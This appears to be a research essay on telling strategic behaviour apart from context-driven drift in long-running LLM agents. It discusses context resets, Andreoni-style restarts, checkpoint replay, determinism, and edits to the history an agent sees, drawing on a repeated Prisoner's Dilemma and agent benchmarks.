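Better statistics can't remove a more basic ambiguity between an agent's goals and its mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) considers an observer trying to infer what an agent values when the agent may also make mistakes. The paper divides behavior into a reward function, which gives the agent's goals, and a planner, which turns those goals into actions and can be perfectly rational, biased or perverse. The observer sees only the policy that the two produce together.

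Every policy has many such explanations. In the opening case, the agent may want points and have good reason to defect from round 121 on. It may want points and have started to make mistakes. It may plan flawlessly and have the goal of making exactly the moves it made, or it may have the opposite goal and always do the opposite of what serves it. It may have no goals and only map histories to moves. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that these explanations can agree on every action in every possible situation, so no amount of observed behavior could distinguish them.

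"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" shows that choosing the simplest explanation also fails. The odd explanations, such as a flawless planner that wants exactly what it did, are always within a small constant of the complexity of the simplest explanation available. A description with realistic goals and biases will usually be more complicated, so an observer who prefers it must make assumptions about goals or rationality that the behavior alone doesn't support.

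A game experiment can supply some of these. The experimenter decides what earns points, tells the agent to maximise them and controls what it knows. Economists call this inducing values, and Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024) apply it to language models in auctions in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*. They tell each bidder what the item is worth to it and instruct it to maximise expected profit. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder pays its own bid, and n bidders have private values drawn evenly from a range starting at zero, each bidder should in theory bid (n−1)/n of its value. With five bidders, a bidder who values the item at $50 should bid $40. A bid of $45 is a $5 error because the experimenter has set the goal.

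Offering $45 is an error only if the model has adopted that goal. A bidder that also cared about winning might be right to offer it. Human subjects in such experiments are paid according to their results, which gives them a reason to care about the assigned payoffs, while a model has only the instruction. The same doubt applies to Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation in final rounds.

Judging an agent's moves in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma also requires an assumption about how its partner plays. When the game is likely enough to continue, permanent defection by both players and cooperation backed by the threat of punishment can both be equilibria, so there is no single correct move to compare with the agent's. The experimenter can supply the assumption by programming the partner. If the partner punishes one defection forever, the best reply follows from the payoffs and the chance of another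 round, and the experimenter can measure departures that lower the agent's payoff. The agent must also have a chance to learn how the partner behaves. Otherwise, a departure may only reflect a reasonable but wrong guess.

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer tries to infer what an agent wants. Identifying strategic change, as defined here, requires only finding out whether the agent's actions depend on their consequences, which is a property of its policy regardless of what it wants. But a run of 150 rounds contains only one action at each of 150 histories. It includes the move at round 150 after 149 rounds of transcript, but not the move the same model would have made in the same position with a clean context.

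## Fresh agents and context resets

To find out what the model would have done at round 150 with a clean context, a researcher can give it one and run that round. Papers usually call this a reset, but the word covers at least four procedures that remove different things.

| Control | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh agent with no history | All past moves, messages, notes and summaries | Instructions, payoffs and the current position |
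| Fresh agent with the full record | Nothing, if the text is identical; otherwise the original layout and anything the record omits, such as private reasoning | Every recorded move and message |
| Same agent with a shortened context | Older text, and any facts that the summary leaves out | Instructions, plus a summary or the latest rounds |
| Same agent in a reset environment | Files, variables, stock or scores that the run has built up | The whole history |

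For a model with fixed weights, "fresh" and "same" describe only the text that it receives.

How much a fresh agent loses depends on how much of the earlier progress is stored in the environment. *CompAct-Bench* (2026), a test of methods for summarising an agent's context, picks a point in a successful run and gives the model the original instructions and the environment as it was at that point, without the history or a summary. In a programming task, the environment contains the edits made so far, so a fresh agent can build on them. In a web search, the environment stores none of the progress, so a fresh agent loses every candidate already found or ruled out.

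The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is closer to the web search. Its current position is only a round number and two scores, while the history records the partner's conduct. The scores can still reveal some of that conduct. If both players cooperated for 119 rounds and the partner alone defected in round 120, the agent has 357 points and the partner 362. A fresh agent that sees those totals can infer that the partner has defected, so an experimenter who wants to remove the history must also hide the scores.

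### Repeating an identical call

Giving a fresh agent an exact copy of the context doesn't reset anything. The software makes a new call to the model for every round, so the defection at round 121 already came from a fresh call that had received 120 rounds of text. Pasting the same text into a new session only draws another sample from the same distribution, π(action | history).

Such samples help rule out chance. If the model defects in 1 of 20 repeats, the original defection was probably a fluke. If it defects in 18 of 20, that history reliably produces defection, though the count doesn't show which part of the history is responsible. If the researcher also saves the exact context from round 30 and resubmits it after the run with the same settings, a clear fall in cooperation means that the model or the software behind it has changed.

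Giving a fresh agent the full record in a different form changes what the control tests. The researcher might present the 120 rounds as a table of both players' moves instead of a conversation in which the model reads its own earlier replies. The table preserves the facts about the partner but gives the model less of its own writing to imitate. A copied transcript can also omit information that affected the original agent's behavior, because some agent software stores the model's private reasoning or long-term notes elsewhere.

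### Restarting a game with human players

Experimental economists faced a similar problem with people, whose memories they couldn't erase. In public goods games, players tend to contribute a lot at first and less in later rounds. In *Why Free Ride?*, Andreoni (1988) tested two explanations for the decline. Players might gradually learn that contributing costs them money, or they might understand this from the start, contribute early to keep the others contributing, and stop as the last round approaches.

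Each player in a group of five received 50 tokens per round for ten rounds. A player earned one cent for each token kept. Each token put into the common pool earned every member half a cent, or 2.5 cents in total. The group therefore earned most if everyone contributed everything, but each player earned most by contributing nothing. Thirty players, called Partners, stayed in the same groups throughout. A computer reshuffled the other forty, called Strangers, after every round, so they had little to gain from a reputation for generosity.

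The Partners gave less than the Strangers in all ten rounds, averaging 16.6 tokens against 20.7, although strategic play should have made the Partners more generous. The Partners' contributions fell from 24.1 tokens in round 1 to 5.8 in round 10, and the Strangers' fell from 25.4 to 12.2.

Andreoni ran the experiment twice. In the second run, he surprised the players after round 10 by telling them that they had finished early and would play another ten rounds under the same rules. If learning had caused the decline, contributions should have stayed low, because players who had learned that contributing doesn't pay would still know it in round 11.

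The 15 Partners in that run went back to within 0.2 tokens of their round 1 average and stayed near their original path for the next two rounds. The 20 Strangers rose from 9.9 tokens to 14.5, then fell to 5.3 by round 13, when Andreoni stopped the game for lack of money.

So simple learning can't explain the Partners' decline, but the rebound could have several other causes. Andreoni suggests that people may follow a rule of thumb for the start of a group project, or that the Partners were trying again to establish a norm of giving. They might also have learned that contributing is costly without learning to reason backward from the last round. More experience may not remove the rebound. Andreoni cites an earlier study of ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas in which cooperation still rebounded after 25 games. His own evidence on Partners is thin because it comes from only three groups of five people.

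Rachel Croson repeated the experiment in *Partners and strangers revisited* (1996), with 24 Partners and 24 Strangers in groups of four. The restart again affected Partners much more than Strangers. But her Partners gave more than her Strangers in the first ten rounds, and she judged her results compatible with strategic play. Andreoni and Croson's *Partners versus Strangers* (2008) counted thirteen comparisons, of which four found that Strangers gave more, five found that Partners gave more, and four found no difference. The rebound after a restart seems more robust than the difference in giving. *Punctuated decline of human cooperation* found a rebound outside the laboratory, in lending groups that stayed together over several loans. Their rate of financial contribution fell by 0.64 percent a round within a loan cycle and rose by 4.24 percent on average when a new cycle began.

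Researchers could use Andreoni's procedure with language models by resetting the environment while keeping the history. The software would announce a new set of rounds with the same partner and leave the whole transcript in place. If the agent starts cooperating again, the transcript's length probably wasn't why it had stopped, because the transcript is now even longer.

The announcement is also new text, and it might interrupt a pattern that the model had been copying. The Strangers' brief rise suggests that a restart can change behavior even when it changes almost nothing about incentives. In *Not just like starting over*, a message from a group's leader revived cooperation significantly more than a restart alone. A researcher could control for the effect of the message by giving some agents an equally prominent one that doesn't start a new game.

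### Resetting a code environment

Agents that write programs or run businesses build up a lot of work outside their context. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 68 data-analysis tasks adapted from public notebooks. A task has 33 requests on average, and the agent answers them in one continuous session, so a table it builds at turn 3 is still available at turn 30. Later requests may revise a definition, try a temporary assumption or go back to an earlier version. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 points between the first and last tenth of the tasks.

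In a separate experiment with GPT-5.4, Xu and colleagues cleared the code environment once per task. The agent lost its variables and intermediate results but could still read the conversation. The reset came at turn 2, 4, 6 or 15, and always at turn 15 for a task of average length. The researchers compared accuracy on the turns after the reset with accuracy on the same turns in an uninterrupted run. They excluded five tasks in which the uninterrupted run answered at most one turn correctly.

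The reset slightly improved accuracy on tasks where the uninterrupted run had scored below 70 percent, but substantially lowered it on tasks where that run had scored above 70 percent. Xu and colleagues explain that a reset removes good work along with errors. If an agent has saved a wrongly filtered table, every answer based on it will be wrong, and deleting the table forces the agent to start again from the conversation. If the table was right, the agent gains nothing from rebuilding it and may make a new mistake. Errors inherited from earlier turns were the largest group of long-horizon errors in their failure analysis, which supports this explanation.

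Some of this pattern would appear even if resets did nothing. Xu and colleagues grouped the tasks by their score in the uninterrupted run, so the top group includes tasks that scored well partly by luck and would tend to score lower in any second run. Their figures suggest that this effect is small. GPT-5.4's average score had a standard deviation of 0.81 points over three full runs, which implies about 0.81 × √68 = 6.7 points for a single task if the tasks vary independently. Scores vary far more between tasks, with a standard deviation of about 31 points, judging by the confidence interval for the average. A task that scored 85 percent would therefore average about 83 percent in a second run, and a task that scored 15 percent would average about 16. Luck might explain a slight gain among the lowest-scoring tasks, but not a substantial loss among the highest-scoring ones.

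The agent could still see the conversation, so a shorter context can't explain the gains. The average number of steps agents took per request fell by 4.3 over the course of a task, and deleting an agent's tables forces it to look at the data again. This extra checking, rather than the removal of bad tables, may explain the gains. Asking the agent to recheck its tables while leaving them in place would show how much of the gain comes from the checking.

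### Shortening the context

If a long context harms an agent, a shorter one should help. Mittal (2026) tested this in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* with 10,664 runs by nine models. The tasks were keeping account balances, following a variable through a series of reassignments, and applying a series of edits to a short string. Each task had 2 to 32 operations, and the models received the same tasks in three formats.

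In the natural format, the model got one instruction per turn and could see the whole conversation. The compressed format had the same number of turns, but the model saw only the most recent part of the conversation and a state carried forward from earlier turns. Mittal's padded format put all the instructions into a single prompt.

Mittal measured the decline in the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the success rate. Each doubling of the number of operations lowered the log-odds by 0.44 in the natural format, 0.69 in the compressed format and 0.40 in the single prompt. Each doubling therefore cut the odds to 64, 50 and 67 percent of their previous value, respectively. If all three had started at 80 percent success with 2 operations, they would have fallen to about 41, 20 and 45 percent with 32. The single prompt actually started lower, and the natural format did best at every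 length.

Mittal concludes that agents decline because of the number of steps, not the length of the context. The experiment shows that cutting the context can do harm, but it doesn't show that length is harmless. The compressed format removed information along with text, including, as Mittal acknowledges, the model's own earlier reasoning. An agent that carried forward a wrong balance may no longer have had the instructions it needed to correct it. In the other two formats, every extra operation also added text, so steps and length increased together. Separating their effects would require running the same operations with irrelevant text added.

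The near-equal slopes of −0.44 and −0.40 also leave the question open. They don't differ significantly (p = 0.51), but that isn't evidence that they are equal.

An agent's success rate can also fall on longer tasks without any change in the agent. Mittal fits most of the results with a geometric law, in which each step succeeds independently with probability r and a task of H steps succeeds with probability r^H. When r is 0.9, the agent completes 81 percent of 2-step tasks but only 19 percent of 16-step tasks, because the longer tasks give it more chances to fail, even though it is as reliable at the sixteenth step as at the first.

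Accuracy at individual steps is better evidence of change. In Mittal's long runs, it fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third. Even this measure can overstate the decline. If an agent gets an account balance wrong at step 10, its balance at step 20 will usually be wrong too, even if it has done every later sum correctly. Checking whether each answer follows from the agent's previous balance would separate new mistakes from those carried over.

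The study's forecasts for longer tasks don't follow from its law. Mittal reports an average reliability of 0.61 per step and projects 42 percent success at 8 steps and 24 percent at 100. But 0.61⁸ is about 0.02, and 0.61¹⁰⁰ is effectively zero. No single per-step reliability fits both forecasts, because 42 percent at 8 steps requires about 0.90 and 24 percent at 100 steps requires about 0.986. Averaging separate forecasts for different models could produce such figures. If half the models had perfect reliability and half had 0.22, average reliability would be 0.61 and long-run success would stay at 50 percent. Such a curve would describe the mix of models and couldn't predict any one model's success.

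All four of the study's tasks are synthetic. Only one required real tool use, and it wasn't part of the comparison of formats. In that task, the model had to follow a hidden chain of links by inspecting one link at a time. Seven of the nine models always succeeded with 2 links, but none succeeded more than a third of the time with 16. The models included Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and a version of Llama with about one billion parameters, so the rates are weak evidence about current leading systems.

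### Why recovery is ambiguous

In a game with another player, removing the history also removes the reasons for trusting or punishing that player. Suppose the agent in the opening case defects because its partner betrayed it in round 120. A fresh agent doesn't know about the betrayal and will probably cooperate. A fresh agent will probably also cooperate if the partner did nothing wrong and the original agent defected because the transcript had become too long. If cooperation after a reset is 90 percent likely under both explanations, observing it isn't evidence for either one.

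A fresh agent that still defects is a little more informative, because neither the betrayal nor the long transcript can be influencing it. It may be responding to the payoffs or to instructions that mention an approaching last round. But it may also defect because it has no reason to trust anyone, and in several games models without memory hardly cooperate. The researcher should therefore also test a fresh agent at an early round, to see how it behaves before anything has gone wrong.

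A better comparison adds an agent that receives a short, accurate record of what happened instead of the whole transcript. The record might say that both players cooperated for 119 rounds and that the partner then defected once. The hypothetical cooperation rates below show what each explanation would predict for an agent whose cooperation rate falls from 98 percent at round 30 to 20 percent at round 150.

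| What the agent sees | Round 30 | Round 150, if it is retaliating | Round 150, if length is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 98 | 20 | 20 |
| No history | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Short accurate record | 96 | 25 | 90 |

Only the short record separates the two explanations. With it, the agent's cooperation falls by 71 points if the agent is retaliating (compared with 78 with the full transcript), but by only 6 if length is the cause. Twenty calls for each entry would be enough to tell 25 percent from 90 percent, so the test is cheap for most models.

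The software should write the short record from its own log of moves, because an agent that wrongly believes its partner defected would include that mistake in its summary. A fresh agent reading the summary would retaliate too, and the researcher would mistake a misreading for a strategic response.

Even an accurate record can mislead by leaving out details such as the partner's explanation for a defection. A betrayal also stands out more in a three-sentence record than in a transcript of 150 rounds, so the short record may make the agent more vengeful than it was with the full transcript. The researcher can check for this by trying several accurate records that differ in wording and detail. If they produce very different cooperation rates, none of them can safely replace the original history.

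When the short record restores cooperation, the cause could be the length of the transcript, the model's tendency to copy its own replies, or some fact that the record left out. The full table of moves helps separate these explanations. The table and the original conversation both contain every move, so if the agent cooperates with the table but defects with the conversation, the defection probably comes from the messages, the layout or its own earlier replies. If it also defects with the table, the short record may have omitted a move that mattered, or even the table may be too long.

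Agents that work in an environment need one more comparison, because the fault may lie in the files or tables they have saved. *CompAct-Bench* includes runs that remove the agent's history and either leave the environment as the earlier run left it or restore its original state. Xu and colleagues kept the history and cleared the environment. Together with an uninterrupted run, these cover all four combinations of keeping or clearing the history and the environment. If an agent recovers only when the environment is cleared, the likely cause is a bad file or table. If it recovers only when the history is cleared, the cause is more likely something in the history's text, which may still have given the agent a good reason to act differently.

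All of these comparisons assume that the agents are in the same position when they choose. That is easy to arrange in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the position consists of the current round and two scores. A simulated business may have unpaid bills and deliveries on the way, and a fresh agent that starts without them faces a different decision.

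## Replaying a run from a saved state

Unpaid bills and pending deliveries are easy to reproduce if the software saved the run's state before the agent made its choice. This saved state, or *checkpoint*, should include the environment's files, databases and scores, and the position of any random-number generator it uses. It should also include the agent's notes and other stored memory, and the exact text and settings the software sent to the model.

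To *replay* a decision, the researcher loads the checkpoint into a fresh copy of the environment, sends the model the saved text many times and counts how often it chooses each move. To replay the rest of the run, the researcher carries out each of those moves in its own copy of the environment and lets the agent continue, perhaps for 30 rounds. Fifty copies give 50 possible futures, whose cooperation rates or final scores the researcher can compare with those from another checkpoint.

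If nobody saved a checkpoint, a complete log may be enough to rebuild one. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) studies agents that handle refunds and orders for a simulated online shop. Its software resets the shop, repeats the recorded actions and checks that every response matches the log byte for byte. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) restarts a multi-agent system and feeds it the recorded model outputs and tool results. The replay stops if the system makes a request that differs from the recorded one.

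### Fifty samples at rounds 20 and 150

Suppose the agent in the opening case cooperated at round 20 and defected at round 150, and the researcher samples 50 moves from each checkpoint. If k of n samples are defections and p = k/n, the Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true probability:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. The table shows one hypothetical result for round 20 and two for round 150.

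| Checkpoint | Defections in 50 samples | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Round 20 | 2 | 1 to 13 percent |
| Round 150, if the tendency has changed | 41 | 69 to 90 percent |
| Round 150, if the live move was an unlucky draw | 3 | 2 to 16 percent |

With 41 defections, the probability has clearly risen, by between 62 and 87 percentage points. With 3 defections, there is no sign of a change, and the live agent's defection at round 150 was a rare outcome from that position. Fifty samples are too few to detect smaller differences reliably, because near 50 percent the interval extends about 13 points each way. Narrowing that to 7 points takes about 200 samples.

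These intervals cover only the randomness of sampling from one history. Before calling the new tendency settled, the researcher should check that it appears at several nearby rounds, such as 140, 145 and 150. A claim about how this model usually behaves late in a game also requires other runs, because all 50 samples come from the same one.

When the move is a single word, a researcher can read the action probabilities from the model's output, as Lorè and colleagues did, instead of making the 50 calls. This doesn't work for a model that reasons before it acts, because the probability of the final word depends on the reasoning it happened to sample.

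### Typical moves and typical runs

Suppose the agent defects only 4 percent of the time in replays from round 121. In replays from round 122, where the history includes the original defection and the partner's response, it keeps defecting 90 percent of the time. The defection at round 121 was then unusual, but the later ones were the agent's typical response to the history that followed from it.

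The run might still have broken down without that move. If the agent has a 4 percent chance of a stray defection in each round, the chance of at least one in rounds 121 through 150 is 1 − 0.96³⁰, or 71 percent. So a researcher has to choose which of three questions to ask: whether a move was typical at that point, which earlier step made the outcome likely, or whether the run would have gone the same way again. Here the move was atypical, it started the collapse, and a collapse was likely eventually even without it.

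An agent that succeeds at a task can fail when the whole run is repeated. Luan and colleagues gave 200 web tasks to three multi-agent systems, all using DeepSeek V4 Flash at temperature 0. They repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 of them failed at least once. At most 64 of the 600 original runs had succeeded, so some of the successes were probably lucky.

They also tried to reproduce 536 failures. The same failure came back in 68 percent of complete reruns and in 81 percent of replays that fed back the recorded steps before it. The gain was about 10 points when replays fixed two or three steps, as most did, and about 26 points when they fixed nine or more. Language models judged whether two failures were the same, and a human audit of 72 judgments confirmed five errors, all repeats that the models had missed.

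A replay can end differently even when its prefix exactly matches the original run. In one case, three replays reconstructed identical steps and then gave three different unsupported answers. In another, Wikipedia returned data during the original run but refused the request during the replay.

### Finding the step that mattered

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) looks for the step responsible for a run's outcome by redrawing each decision in turn. At step k, the agent's state sₖ includes its instructions and all earlier messages. The agent draws an action aₖ from π(· | sₖ), and the environment returns an observation. A scoring rule rates the finished run from 0 to 1. To test step k, the method keeps the recorded actions before it, draws aₖ again from the same model and lets the run continue. It repeats this many times and compares the distribution of outcomes with the recorded outcome.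 The software can also force an action, replace an observation, edit the history or switch models at step k.

Redrawing a step also redraws every step after it, so redrawing a harmless move at round 10 could seem to prevent the collapse at round 121. Shah therefore attributes the outcome to the last step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero, and calls this the point of commitment.

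I think this rule finds the last round at which the run could still avoid further defection, which may not be the round where its behavior changed. In the example above, 5 of 50 replays from round 122 would avoid further defection, which is enough to rule out a zero effect. The rule would therefore pick round 122 or later, even though a different move at round 121 was much more likely to prevent an immediate collapse. With more replays, smaller late effects become detectable, so the rule can place the point of commitment even later.

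In one of Shah's tests, the outcome is bad only if two steps both fail, and the stated total effect of 0.91 implies that each fails 30 percent of the time when redrawn. Redrawing both steps gives a bad outcome with probability 0.3² = 0.09, so redrawing the first step and everything after it has an effect of 1 − 0.09 = 0.91. Redrawing only the second step has an effect of 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. The two effects add up to 1.61, so adding them counts some of the effect twice.

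Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, divide the total among the steps without counting anything twice. A step's Shapley value is how much holding it at its recorded value raises the probability of a bad outcome, averaged over every order in which the steps could be fixed. If the other step is free to vary, fixing one failed step raises the probability by 0.21, from 0.09 to 0.30. If the other step is already fixed, it raises the probability by 0.70, from 0.30 to 1. The average is 0.455 for each step, and the two shares add up to 0.91. Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45, and about zero for a third step that didn't matter.

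In a game, this calculation can create strange histories. For example, it might redraw the defection at round 121 but keep the retaliation it led to at round 123, so the agent retaliates for a defection that never happened. Shah validated the method only on small artificial causal models with known answers, and the method's demonstrations use stand-ins for real tools. We don't yet know whether the method identifies the right step in a long run by a real agent.

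*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) replaces a step with a correction instead of sampling it again. A language model writes three minimally edited versions of each step in a failed run. A step gets a responsibility score of 1 if at least one version turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise. The method keeps the successful version closest to the original. It repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7 percent) across arithmetic, programming, web search and medical browsing.

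For many of those runs, nobody executed the repaired version. The software ran the code in the programming tasks, but for web search and medical browsing a language model predicted whether the repair would work. The paper describes the arithmetic repairs both as executed and as predicted. In a manual audit of 30 repairs from each browsing benchmark, the model's predictions of success had a precision of 90.9 percent for web search and 86.2 percent for medical browsing.

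The model proposing repairs also received the correct answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. On web search, the full method repaired only 21.9 percent of failures, and performance fell by 21 points when the answer was withheld. If both figures describe the same tasks, the method repaired almost no failures without the answer.

An edit can also pass by luck if the score requires only one success in three attempts. Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs at randomly chosen steps without changing the agent's action, and 27.7 percent of the continuations succeeded. If each replay independently had that chance of success, an edit with no effect would succeed at least once in three tries 62 percent of the time.

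Canale and Soulis correct for this with a placebo. They run five continuations with the new action and five with the agent's original action at the same step, then subtract the second success rate from the first. The step has to be the same because the original action's success rate can vary between steps. In one failed run, replaying the original action succeeded in none of five attempts at step 34, three of five at step 42 and one of five at step 43. Most of the models asked to diagnose the failure rewrote an email at step 43, and their corrections usually succeeded all five times. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund at step 42 and got no successes, compared with three for the original action, so its correction apparently made things worse.

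### What a checkpoint can miss

A run resumed from an exact copy of a checkpoint can still diverge from the path the original run would have taken. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this with 24 saved states from a simulated tool-using task. A fixed program that knew the right answers continued each run, so no language model took part. Tool calls failed at random, 5 percent of the time in one condition and 20 percent in the other.

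Each state was restored five times in processes with the same random seed. The five copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the live run in 9 states at the lower failure rate and 20 at the higher one.

A seed fixes a long sequence of random numbers, and the checkpoint hadn't recorded the live run's position in it. If the live run had used 37 numbers before the checkpoint, it would continue with the 38th, while a restored copy would start again from the first. Every copy restarted the sequence in this way, so comparing the copies with one another couldn't reveal the error. They disagreed with the live run in 38 and 83 percent of states, close to the 45 and 84 percent expected from independent random numbers.

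When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored the position in the random-number sequence, all 24 states matched the live run at both failure rates. Rebuilding a state by replaying the recorded steps from the start also worked, because the replay drew the same random numbers.

The final grade never differed in any of these tests because the program retried failed calls, so a comparison of outcomes would have missed the problem. Runs of language-model agents can also differ while their outcomes match. In *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), clinical agents produced 38 groups of five repeated runs in which the medical orders differed but the pass-or-fail verdict was the same. In 36 of those groups, all five runs failed.

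Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, examined how much the choice of check matters. They took 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated world of phone, music, email and payment apps, and reran the recorded code without calling a model. They replayed each run twice under each of two procedures, for 284 attempts. The strict check required the same printed output, database changes and verdict.

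With the settings declared in the original records, 42 of the 71 runs passed. When the software also reset the random-number generator before every interaction, 68 passed. Most of the difference came from the printed expiry times of login tokens. When the check ignored printed text, 66 runs passed without the reset and 70 with it, so the gap shrank from 26 runs to 4. In those four, the databases themselves differed.

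This choice matters especially for research on late behavior, because discarding every run that fails the strict check might remove most of the long runs. Of the 24 runs with at least 20 interactions, only 4 passed the strict check with the declared settings, while 21 passed after the repeated resets. Liu and Lu note that long runs also tended to involve repeated logins, so length itself may not have caused the failures.

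Ignoring the text isn't always safe either, because a live agent might react to it. Even a strict match can miss important state. In one run that passed under both procedures, one version had used 20 different login tokens and the other had reused one. After the same additional program logged out in both versions, the first could still add a playlist using its earliest token, while the second got an authentication error. None of these continuations included a live model, so the study doesn't show how often such differences change an agent's behavior.

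### Exact and distributional replay

*Exact replay* repeats the live run move for move. *Distributional replay* only has to produce each possible continuation with the same probability as the live run, which is enough for estimating how often an agent defects at round 150. Exact replay is useful for testing a claim about a single run, such as the claim that changing one message caused a quarrel ten rounds later, because it keeps chance events the same in the run with the changed message and the run without it.

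Exact replay is often impossible when a company hosts the model on its servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp made four repeated calls to a hosted model with the same text and seed at temperature 1, and none reproduced the original response. When they ran a model on their own servers, it reproduced all 34 calls and two complete runs. Four calls is a very small sample, and the provider may have ignored the seed.

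Setting the temperature to 0 makes a replay more repeatable, but not completely. The model should then always choose the most probable next token, but rounding errors can change which token that is. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals. Servers process several requests together, and the size of the batch can change that order. In an analysis quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Thinking Machines Lab identifies varying server load, and therefore varying batch size, as the main reason that hosted models give different answers to the same prompt. According to Anthropic's software documentation, results at temperature 0 aren't fully deterministic.

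A tiny numerical difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and all later text then follows from that token. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes two programming runs at temperature 0 that matched for 93 tokens and then diverged, and only one solved the task. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 113 of 980 web-development tasks changed between pass and fail across two equivalent runs at temperature 0. Short answers vary less. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts and found a distinct-output rate of about 0.24 for the hosted GPT-4o mini and 0.09 for Llama 3.1 8B.

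*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these numerical effects barely changed token probabilities near 0 or 1 but could noticeably change those between 0.2 and 0.8. An agent that is about equally likely to cooperate or defect is therefore harder to replay exactly than one that is much more likely to do one than the other.

Researchers who run their own models can avoid most of this variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that makes responses repeatable, even above temperature 0, if each request has a seed. The average slowdown is about 34 percent. For hosted models, *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends archiving the raw outputs and any system fingerprint, an identifier for the provider's current configuration.

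Whichever standard the researcher uses, they have to compare the restored run with the live run before changing the history. Otherwise, a difference between the live run and an edited replay could come from the restoration. Restoring an unedited copy alongside the edited one isolates the effect of the edit, but the copies may share a fault, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp's did. Checking the copies against what happened requires the live run or a careful reconstruction from its log.

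A live run provides only one continuation per checkpoint, so testing distributional replay takes many checkpoints. Suppose a researcher saves 100 checkpoints, at rounds chosen in advance, and samples 50 moves from each. If the restored agents defect in 30 percent of all samples, the live agents should have defected at about 30 of the 100 rounds. If they defected at 60, the checkpoints are probably missing something. The rounds are chosen in advance because a researcher who looks only at rounds where the live agent defected will find that restored agents defect less often than the live agent did, even if the replay is perfect.

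### Replaying the other players

In a game between language models, each partner's history and memory need saving too. Even small details can matter. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) found that groups of agents produced different conversations in separate runs at temperature 0, and attributed this to the different names and identifiers the agents received at the start.

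The researcher must also decide what the partner does after the checkpoint.

| Partner after the checkpoint | What the replay estimates |
|---|---|
| Repeats its recorded moves | How the agent responds to that fixed series of moves |
| Follows a programmed strategy | How the run would go against that strategy |
| Continues as a live agent from its own saved state | How often this pair would reach a given outcome |

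The choice doesn't affect a single replayed decision, because the partner's earlier moves are already in the history, but it matters once the run continues. Suppose the agent defected at round 121 and the partner retaliated at round 122. If the agent cooperates at round 121 in a replay but the partner repeats its recorded moves, the partner will punish a defection that didn't happen in the replay. The agent may then defect in response, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that round 121 made no difference.

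A programmed partner avoids this and adds no randomness if its strategy is deterministic. But a program that always forgives after one round can't show what would have happened with the original partner, which may not have forgiven so soon. Replays with a live partner can show this, but they vary more, so the researcher needs more of them. A collapse may also begin with the live partner, so the researcher should redraw both players' moves before attributing the collapse to either one.

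If the restored game passes all these checks and the agent defects in 41 of 50 samples at round 150, its defection is a stable response to that history, but not necessarily a strategic one. The agent could be punishing a betrayal or copying the defections already in its context. A high defection rate across replays isn't a sign of strategy, because a model stuck in a loop might defect all 50 times, while a player that deliberately randomises to stay unpredictable might defect only 25.

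## Changing the history the agent sees

The researcher has to change the history to find out whether the agent is punishing a betrayal or copying earlier defections. They restore the checkpoint from round 150, alter one feature of the text the model is about to read, and sample another 50 moves. If the agent defects in 41 of 50 samples with the original history and 8 of 50 with the edited one, the altered feature accounts for most of the defection at that point in the run.

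### Four kinds of edit

Pakhomov and Nijkamp name four kinds of edit, and each tests a different explanation.

| Edit | Example from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired error | Correct a note in which the agent wrongly recorded a defection by its partner | The agent is acting on its own earlier mistake |
| Same text, different source | Move the sentence "this partner will defect again" from the agent's notes to a message from someone else | The agent treats a claim differently because it appears to be its own |
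| Length-matched placebo | Replace the old rounds with equally long text that has nothing to do with the game | The length of the history causes the change |
| Inserted error or summary | Put the false note, or a compacted summary, into the history at round 30, when the agent still cooperates | The suspected cause is enough to produce the change |

Insertion adds a suspected cause to a healthy run, while repair removes it from a run that has already gone wrong. Doing both helps because a change in behavior can have two causes that are each sufficient. Suppose a false note about the partner and a very long transcript would each make the agent defect. Correcting the note at round 150 would not stop the defection, because the transcript is still long, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the note was harmless. Inserting the same note at round 30, when the transcript is still short, would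 reveal its effect.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp use "placebo" for both inert text and idealized content, such as an invented record of perfect cooperation. Only inert text isolates the effect of length, because a record of perfect cooperation also gives the agent a reason to trust its partner. But even irrelevant text can affect a model. In the experiment by Lorè and colleagues, sentences about the color of the sky made one model switch actions less often. Researchers should therefore try several unrelated fillers and check that they give similar results.

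### Repaired histories in a damaged environment

Editing only the transcript can create a situation that no real run could reach. Suppose a coding agent filters a table wrongly at step 10 and saves the result. At step 40, a researcher rewrites step 10 to show the correct filter but doesn't change the saved file. The transcript now contradicts the file. The agent may spend several steps looking for a bug, or it may trust the transcript and build on the bad file. Neither reaction shows how it would have behaved if it had filtered the table correctly.

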